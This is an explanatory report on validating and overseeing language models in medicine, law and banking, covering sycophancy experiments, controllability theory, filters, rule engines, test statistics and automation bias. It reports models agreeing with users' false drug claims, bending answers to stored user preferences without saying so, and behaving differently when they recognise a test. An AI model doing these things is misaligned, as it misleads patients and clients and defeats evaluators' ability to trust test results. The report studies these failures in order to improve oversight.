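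Fourteen of those 15 models were open-weight, and the other was GPT-4, which is several generations old. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were less sensitive to wording, though the study of small clinical models found no clear relationship between size and sensitivity. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites an earlier clinical study of older systems in which performance varied by 8–50% with phrasing and by 5–18% with the order of the information.

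### Giving way to a mistaken user

Models often go along with mistakes in a user's input, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It probably comes in part from training on people's ratings, which can reward an answer for seeming helpful.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models would give false information about 50 drugs that have both a generic and a brand name. Each request treated the two names as different drugs, for example by asking the model to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases, and Llama 3 8B in 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but in fewer than half of the cases.

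Added instructions helped a great deal. Permission to refuse raised GPT-4's refusals from none to 32 out of 50. When the prompt also told the models to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 47 cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 31. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact the user will get wrong. A hospital can write an instruction about drug names but cannot anticipate every false belief a patient might have.

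More recent models resist open disagreement better but still give way to less direct pressure. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions about companies' financial reports. They told a model that its answer was wrong, either with or without proposing a different wrong answer. In another test, they added invented information about the user's beliefs and preferences that pointed away from the correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models on FinanceBench, one of the two question sets.

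| Model | No pressure | Told it is wrong | Offered a wrong answer | User's preferences added | Preferences added, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

This matters for banks because financial products often store clients' preferences and add them to each request. The models seldom warned the reader that the preferences had influenced an answer. GPT-5.2 failed to acknowledge them in 76% of the wrong answers they influenced. The preferences didn't always lower scores. On the other question set, where models had to find the evidence themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.65 without the preferences and 0.66 with them.

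In legal advice, the same tendency can look like good service. *DLawBench* (2026), which compares the advice models give in simulated consultations against court records, found that models adopted the client's account of a dispute and then built legal support for it. A lawyer also argues for the client, but has to test the client's account first.

Measured rates of sycophancy depend on how researchers challenge the model's answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked only whether they were sure, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also points out that most tests use one wording for the challenge and do not vary whether the user suggests another answer, although such choices can change the result. The rates are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for predicting how often a given clinic's model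 will change its answer when challenged.

### What any prompt could achieve

All these studies tested particular prompts. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, offers a way to study what any prompt could achieve. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes prompting as open-loop control, in which the operator sets the input in advance without measuring the result, as with a heater on a timer. A doctor who reads a draft and asks for a shorter one is using closed-loop control, as a thermostat does, because the request depends on the result.

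An early paper, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), defined a model's reachable set as all the outputs that some prompt can produce from a given starting text. For each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, a program searched for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make a chosen word the model's most likely continuation. When the chosen word was the one that actually came next in the Wikipedia text, the program succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models tested. When the word was drawn from the model's whole range, from the most to the least likely, the program succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to turn one of the least likely words into the most likely one.

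They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. A prompt of *k* tokens can't produce an output if the existing text pushes the layer away from that output by more than *k*γ, where γ depends on the layer's weights and the existing text. Longer prompts can therefore produce more outputs. Anyone who can write to the model, including an attacker, can use prompts this way, so a deployer can't assume that an output is impossible just because the model rarely produces it.

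Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the idea to conversations. They start from a context *x*₀, such as the opening of a dialogue, and a set *U* of permitted inputs. A scoring program turns each output into a value *y*, for example its formality from 0 to 1. The reachable set is

*R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = {*y* : some sequence of *t* inputs from *U* leads from *x*₀ to *y*}

A professional product has to work from many starting contexts, so the α-controllable set contains only the values reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of them. Suppose a bank wants to set the reading level of its replies to four kinds of complaint. With α = 0.25, a level belongs to the set if some permitted instruction can produce it for at least three of the four. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that if a value had to be reachable from every context, a single hostile context could leave the set empty.

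Nobody can calculate these sets from a large model's weights, so GenCtrl estimates them by sampling. The tester divides the possible values into *N* bins and ignores any bin that the sampled inputs reach with a probability below *p*. To find all the remaining bins from one context with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to run

*m* ≥ max(*N*, ln(δ/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*))

conversations. The number of contexts must be at least

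*k* ≥ ln(εδ′) / ln(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated error in the final set and δ′ is the accepted chance of exceeding it because of the contexts drawn. With *N* = 10, *p* = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the tester needs 180 conversations per context. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ′ at 0.05, the tester needs 57 contexts, or 10,260 conversations in all, for an overall confidence of about 90%.

The method requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it assumes that the values fall into a finite number of bins and that the tester draws contexts and inputs independently from fixed distributions. The guarantee holds only for those distributions and that scoring program, so it no longer applies if a hospital starts to treat a different group of patients. The threshold *p* also matters for safety. A tester who sorts outputs only into safe and unsafe needs about 7,600 conversations for each context to be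 99.9% sure of seeing a dangerous kind of output that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

Cheng and colleagues found that models often failed simple tests. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories at a given level of formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples, none of the models could reach the full range of formality from at least 90% of starting contexts within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models also tended to overshoot when corrected.

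Across versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable set grew with model size. Yet even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random answers would miss by about 0.33. The controllable set can grow despite such errors because a value counts as reachable if any permitted input leads to it, even one that asked for something else. A lawyer needs the output to match the request, which is a stronger property. The models tested were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are more useful as a guide to measuring controllability than as evidence of how controllable current products are.

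### Adjusting the model's internal values

Steering changes the numbers a model computes while it runs, called activations, and leaves its weights alone. It needs a way to read some feature, such as negativity, from the activations and a way to shift it. In a method that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, a developer uses labelled examples to fit a weighted sum *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations in one layer and *z* estimates the feature. If *z* rises above a chosen maximum, the program adds the smallest correction that brings it back:

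*u* = (*z*ₘₐₓ − *z*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

With *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = 0, the reading is 10. If the maximum is 5, the correction is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves *h* to (1.4, 0.2) and lowers the reading to 5. When the reading is within its limits, the program changes nothing.

The method guarantees the value of the weighted sum in that layer, but not the text the model then writes. The sum may capture only part of what people mean by negativity, and later layers transform the activations again. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, the method made the text less negative without making it less natural. A similar weighted sum is unlikely to capture whether a diagnosis is correct, because that depends on facts about the patient that the activations may not contain.

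*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with ordinary prompts on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets ranged from broad aims, such as expressing autonomy, to exact ones, such as using the term "self-authored". Another model scored the results from 0 to 4. On Gemma 2 9B, prompts scored about 3 at every level of detail. The best steering method scored about the same on broad aims but fell to around 2 or below on exact ones, and two simpler methods fell almost to zero.

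A hospital that runs its own model may therefore be able to use steering to soften the tone of its letters, but steering is a poor way to make the letters include a required warning. A firm that can access a model only through a vendor's service usually can't use steering, because the vendor does not expose the model's activations.

### Filters

An output filter checks a model's text before anyone receives it, then passes, blocks or changes it. The simplest filters search for patterns. A bank can use one to block every output that contains a 16-digit card number, but it will miss a number written out in words. To filter by meaning as well, deployers use a trained classifier or a second language model, which also makes errors.

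Suppose 100 of 10,000 discharge letters contain a wrong dose. A filter that catches 95% of wrong letters and stops 1% of correct ones will catch 95 wrong letters and let 5 through. It will also stop 99 correct letters, so more than half of the letters it stops will be correct. A stricter setting lets fewer wrong letters through but stops more correct ones. A second filter helps only by catching errors the first one misses, and two filters built on the same language model may well miss the same errors.

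Filters can also clean the input. Zhao and colleagues had a language model remove biasing information about the user before the main model saw it. The last column of the table above shows the results. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.49 to 0.67 but didn't return to 0.87. The invented preferences were highly technical, and the filtering model could not always distinguish them from relevant facts.

### Rule engines, and what they can guarantee

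A rule engine is a conventional program that applies written conditions to whatever the model proposes. Unlike a prompt, which the model may not follow, the engine executes its rules, so it can block a payment above a limit or require two signatures. Software can also constrain the model while it writes by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero. For example, it can restrict a currency field to approved codes.

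*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in machines and control systems, finds that guarantees and capability are best balanced when a certified controller runs the machine and the language model only adjusts the controller's settings within fixed bounds. It finds guarantees weakest when the model issues actions directly.

A hospital can apply the same idea to an infusion pump. Suppose a model proposes a rate and a rule engine accepts only rates between 2 and 8 millilitres an hour. If the model proposes 12, the engine rejects the rate and alerts a nurse. As long as the engine is correct and every command passes through it, the pump will never run faster than 8, whatever anyone writes in the prompt. But a patient who needs 3 may still get 7, because 7 is within the permitted range.

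The hospital could add a lower maximum rate for patients with poor kidney function, and then more rules for age and other drugs. Each new rule takes part of the decision away from the model. To exclude every unsound rate, the rules would have to state the right range for every patient, and the hospital could then set the rate from the rules alone. Some answers, such as the result of a long calculation, are easier to check than to produce, but there is no complete written test for whether most clinical and legal advice is right.

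A rule can also give the wrong result if it receives incorrect facts. If a language model reads a child's weight from the notes as 80 kg when the record says 8.0 kg, the rule engine will work as designed but enforce the dose limit for an 80 kg patient. The hospital can reduce this risk by taking the weight from a structured field that a nurse has filled in.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that the rules a company writes for its own agent can determine what the agent can reach but not the legal authority under which it acts. For example, a rule engine can restrict a payment agent to approved suppliers and sums below $5,000, but it cannot establish whether the manager who set up the agent was entitled to delegate those payments.

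A law firm can use a rule engine to reject any draft that cites a case missing from a legal database. This stops invented citations if the database is complete, but it does not check whether a real case supports the argument. A bank can require every refusal letter to include at least one reason from an approved list. A letter that gives "insufficient income" will pass, even if the applicant's income had little to do with the score.

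## Testing a system before it is used on real cases

Someone deploying an opaque learned model can only run it on some cases, count the failures and infer how it will behave on the rest. By contrast, a programmer can check the dose limit in an infusion pump's software by reading the line of code that enforces it.

Programmers testing ordinary software can read the code to decide which cases to test. If a program treats all ages from 18 to 64 alike, one test at 40 and a few at the boundaries are enough. But a learned system may treat two almost identical inputs differently, like the network that misread slightly altered pictures of cars, so testers need many cases and some statistics. Testing whether a system performs well enough for its intended use is called validation.

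### Defining the use and the pass mark

Validation starts with a written statement of the use. A hospital can test whether a tool drafts accurate discharge letters for adult surgical patients, but "helps with discharges" is too vague to test. General-purpose models make this step harder. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, warned in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that when a model can take on many new tasks, it may be difficult to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use.

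The deployer then decides what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. The Financial Stability Board recommends setting these thresholds before anyone sees the outputs, where possible. A team that has already seen a score of 94% can easily find reasons to accept it.

Accuracy alone is a poor threshold because some errors cost more than others. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, scores legal research tools by

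*k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where an unnecessary review is a question that the tool passes to a lawyer although the right answer was available, and *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is. Suppose that, in 100 questions, tool A gives 4 wrong citations and 30 unnecessary reviews, while tool B gives 10 and 5. If *k* is 1, B is better, with a score of 15 against 34. If *k* is 10, A is better, with 70 against 105. Demir knows of no measurement of *k* for legal research, so each firm has to choose its own value.

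### Choosing the cases

Test cases should resemble the real work, and someone has to establish the right answer to each. A random sample of past cases gives an estimate of the failure rate. Difficult cases that staff pick are good for finding faults, but the tester has to count them separately because they don't show how often such faults occur.

Demir's study shows how an unrealistic set of cases can mislead. CaseHOLD, a standard legal test, gives a model a passage from a US court opinion and five holdings (points of law that courts have decided). The model must pick the holding for which the opinion cites a particular case. The right holding is always on the list, but a lawyer's search may not find the right authority. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added "none of these" as an option to every question. The accuracy of all ten models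 fell by 9.9 to 18.7 percentage points.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Perplexity's pplx-decider, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, tied at 88% on the standard test. When the correct holding was not among the options, Gemini still picked a holding 38% of the time and pplx-decider did so 57% of the time. A firm that compared only their standard scores would have missed this difference. The text-generating models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more.

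### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a clinic tests its letter-drafting tool on 300 randomly chosen records and finds no wrong doses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 cases the bound is 1%, so the test supports a failure rate below 1%, but not a rate of zero. The table shows what this means for a hospital that sends 1,000 letters a day.

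| Independent cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong letters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the clinic would need about 470 cases to support the same 1% bound. Large tests also take a lot of work. A doctor who spends five minutes on each letter would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000. A deployer usually can't run enough tests for rare but disastrous failures, so it also has to rely on caps, rule engines and other limits outside the model.

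Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. If a triage tool screens 3,000 patients, 30 of whom have a dangerous condition, and it flags all 30, the result supports a miss rate below 10%, not below 0.1%.

Retesting can also make a result look stronger than it is. If the clinic finds failures, rewrites its instructions and tests them on the same 300 records, a clean result is weak evidence, because staff wrote the new instructions with those records in mind. The clinic needs fresh records for the retest. Even then, trying many versions makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten versions each have a true failure rate of 1% and the clinic tests each on 300 fresh records, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will produce no failures.

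### Varied outputs and missing groups

A language model can produce a different letter each time it receives the same record. The 3/*n* rule still works if the clinic runs each record once, with the settings it will use in practice. It fails if the clinic runs 30 records ten times each and counts the results as 300 cases, because letters drafted from the same record tend to fail together. For *n* records and *m* runs of each, the equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

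*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same record, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always pass or fail together. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 letters are worth about 55 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 5.5% instead of 1%.

Running a test repeatedly shows how reliably a system does a task. The Financial Stability Board describes a gap between capability and reliability, where a system can do a task but not consistently. A model that gets a certain kind of letter right nine times out of ten will usually pass a single test, but it has only a 35% chance of getting ten such letters right in a row.

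More runs can't make up for groups of patients that are missing from the test. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients are children, and the model gets the dose wrong in 20% of their letters but never in an adult's. A test on 300 adults will find no errors, although 2% of the hospital's letters will be wrong. A random sample of 300 patients would include about 30 children and almost certainly reveal the problem. But if the model got 5% of children's letters wrong, a sample of 30 would miss the problem about a fifth of the time. To support a claim that the error rate for children is below 1%, the hospital has to test about 300 children's records.

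### The Epic sepsis model

Differences between hospitals can have the same effect. For example, in 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model would have raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

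Epic's own figures were better, partly because it had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest another possible cause, which is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by relying on the doctor's own judgement.

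*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests elsewhere in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have learned from any one of these figures how the model would perform on its own patients, so it had to test the model on its own records.

### Silent running and staged release

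Testing on stored records can miss practical problems. For example, a blood result in the archive may have reached the system two hours too late to be useful. The next step is therefore to run the system on live cases without anyone acting on its outputs. Staff later compare those outputs with what the professionals decided and what happened to the patients or loans.

Silent running also prevents a system from influencing the results of its own test. Once doctors see sepsis alerts, they may order more cultures and antibiotics. Many studies use those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert can make it more likely that the patient is counted as having sepsis and the alert is counted as correct.

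How long a silent run needs to be depends on how common the important cases are. If an emergency department sees 100 patients a day and 1% have the condition, a month provides only 30 cases. Supporting a claim that the tool misses fewer than 1% of cases would take at least 300 days, even if it missed none.

A silent run can't show how people will respond to the outputs. Doctors may ignore good alerts or trust bad ones. The deployer therefore releases the system in stages. A hospital might start with one ward where a doctor approves every output, then add wards, and only later let the system do more by itself. Each stage needs its own pass mark and a way to return to the previous arrangement. If the hospital chooses at random which wards go first, it can compare them with the wards still waiting. Monitoring continues after the last stage because the system may become less accurate over time.

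### A benchmark score and the work it creates

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUCs at the four systems were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

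Epic's figures were therefore a fair guide to how well the new version ranks patients, but they were of little use for predicting how much work it would create. The table gives results with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
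| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but because sepsis was rarer there, a smaller share of its flagged patients developed it than at Oregon or Emory. Staff at any of the four would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that arose within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

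The last row matters most for Michigan. The model can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

The alerts were live during the study, so they may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated for sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. They did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

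### How accurate are legal research tools?

Answers to legal research questions cannot be checked against a lab result such as a blood culture, so people have to judge each one. The 17–33% rate of false or unsupported answers mentioned earlier comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. They then graded the answers by hand.

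Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, answered 65% of the questions accurately. Two products from Thomson Reuters were less accurate, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research at 42% and Ask Practical Law AI at about 20%. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or unsupported answers to roughly one question in six, so a buyer who looked only at that error rate would have thought them equally good. But Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were false or unsupported.

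Many of the errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI described one California decision as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. This answer would have passed a test that checked only whether the cited cases existed.

With 202 questions, a one-in-six rate has a sampling margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Grading added more uncertainty, since a second grader agreed with the first on 85% of a sample of answers. The questions were also not a random sample of lawyers' searches, so a firm using the tools could have seen a higher or lower rate.

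These results are out of date. The tools changed even during the study, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study does not cover two products released in 2025, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel.

More recent results are much better. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions from US law firms without knowing who or what had written each answer. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored 78–81% for accuracy. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, they got 74–78%, while lawyers working without generative AI got 69%. The lawyers may have lost some points because their shorter answers left out elements that the graders expected. The AI products scored 14 percentage points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though only 14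 questions did.

The increase from 65% to about 80% does not measure progress, because the two studies used different products, questions and marking schemes. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing from the later study, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. If those with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

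Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance on AI for New York's courts and lawyers. Under the guidance, lawyers should know a tool's limits and check its work accordingly, but as of mid-2026 Williams found no body of evidence on how often particular tools fail at particular tasks. Legal aid offices and courts are instead told to run their own tests, which tend to be small and hard to compare. Williams proposes a shared test kit that organisations could run on their private files.

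Court records can't fill this gap. Demir cites a public tracker that had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI had no such errors. A firm also can't assume that a newer model will do better. According to Demir, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that invented citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best model from mid-2024.

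### Testing when the developer withholds the details

A deployer can run all the tests described above without the developer's training data or parameters. It needs only inputs, outputs and a way to establish the right answers. It can measure error rates for each group of cases, repeat and reword requests, leave out facts, enter extreme values and include questions that have no right answer. It should test the whole product, because a good score for the foundation model doesn't cover the search program, instructions and filters the vendor added.

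Without access to the training data, the deployer can't establish whether it included the test cases. A model trained on a published test may have memorised the answers. Private records that have never been online are the best protection, but testers can also alter public cases. When Demir removed case names and citations from the CaseHOLD passages, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. When given a citation without the passage, the strongest models still picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. The models had learned much of the case law but did not depend on recognising the case. The passages may still have been in their training data.

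Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a test with no failures supports the 3/*n* bound only if the model could not tell the test cases from real ones.

A deployer also depends on the vendor for permission to test and for notice of changes to the model. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research three times and granted it only after they released their first results. A hospital or law firm has more bargaining power before it signs a contract, so it can ask then for a trial on its own cases, notice of every change, and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

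## Checking outputs before acting on them

Testing misses some errors, so most deployers also have a professional check a system's outputs before anyone acts on them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, signing off on every output achieves nothing unless the reviewer finds and corrects errors.

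### What a reviewer needs

The most obvious requirement for checking outputs is time. If a hospital's model drafts 1,000 letters a day and a doctor spends five minutes on each, checking them all takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A single doctor working one shift would have about 29 seconds per letter, enough to skim it but not to open the patient's record.

The reviewer has to know the subject and how the tool fails. A doctor who has seen a tool for drafting letters copy old doses from earlier ones will check the doses first. The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system. Someone who sees only the letter can judge whether a dose is plausible, but needs the patient's record to tell whether it is right. A summary of the record by the same model is little help, because it may contain the same mistake.

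Reviewers must be free to reject an output without penalty or extra work. If a loan officer has to justify every disagreement with the model in writing but can accept its answer with one click, the bank is encouraging officers to accept. Patel, in *It's still not magic*, a report on AI risks in financial services, warns that review becomes "a tick-box exercise" when staff lack the time, knowledge, standing or confidence to disagree with the system.

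Finally, the deployer needs a record of each output, what the reviewer did with it and why. If loan officers accepted all 2,000 of last month's recommendations, either the model made no mistakes or the officers missed them. The bank can find out which by having someone else examine a sample.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal requirements for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many medical devices, as well as systems that score people's creditworthiness or help courts research and interpret the law. A law firm's own research tool is usually not classified as high-risk.

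Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

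- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune (2026) reports in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies have until December 2027 to comply, but objects that nobody has specified how to do it or who the person should be.

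Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies what reviewers must be able to do, but not what share of errors they must catch. A bank could give its loan officers a manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and still have officers who accept every recommendation the system makes. The article prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

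In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes, and their overrides often make decisions worse. An oversight rule then protects no one and does harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system, present the human reviewer as the safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. Less attention goes to whether the agency should be using the system at all.

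Green proposed requiring agencies to show, with evidence, that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The argument depends on an empirical claim that may hold for some tasks but not others. A reviewer can also help in ways that error rates don't capture, for example by listening to a rejected applicant's account. Even if review often works, it is reasonable to ask an organisation that relies on it to provide evidence that it does. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine.

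### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook something the machine missed. For example, a lawyer may skip a clause because the contract tool didn't flag it. The medical trials mostly test how doctors respond to wrong recommendations.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

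| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show how strongly advice can sway specialists on a task they perform every day. They don't predict error rates in a real clinic, because a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would be unlikely to pass a hospital's tests.

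Advice from a language model has a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

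Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. These are averages over all six cases, so if the three accurate pieces of advice worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

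Doctors sometimes agree with a model's wrong answer by coincidence, because a case that misleads the model may mislead them too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this coincidental agreement. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o showed the doctors its suggestions in a random selection of the consultations and ran unseen in the rest.

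When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion may therefore explain only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and with so few consultations even that difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though the cases were deliberately hard and the doctors had no reference works. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

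*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the researchers planted no errors in the assessments, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a plausible but wrong one.

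### Do explanations protect reviewers?

Showing reviewers what an output was based on is meant to help them notice when it is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial, published in JAMA in 2023, of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

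| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that could be due to chance.

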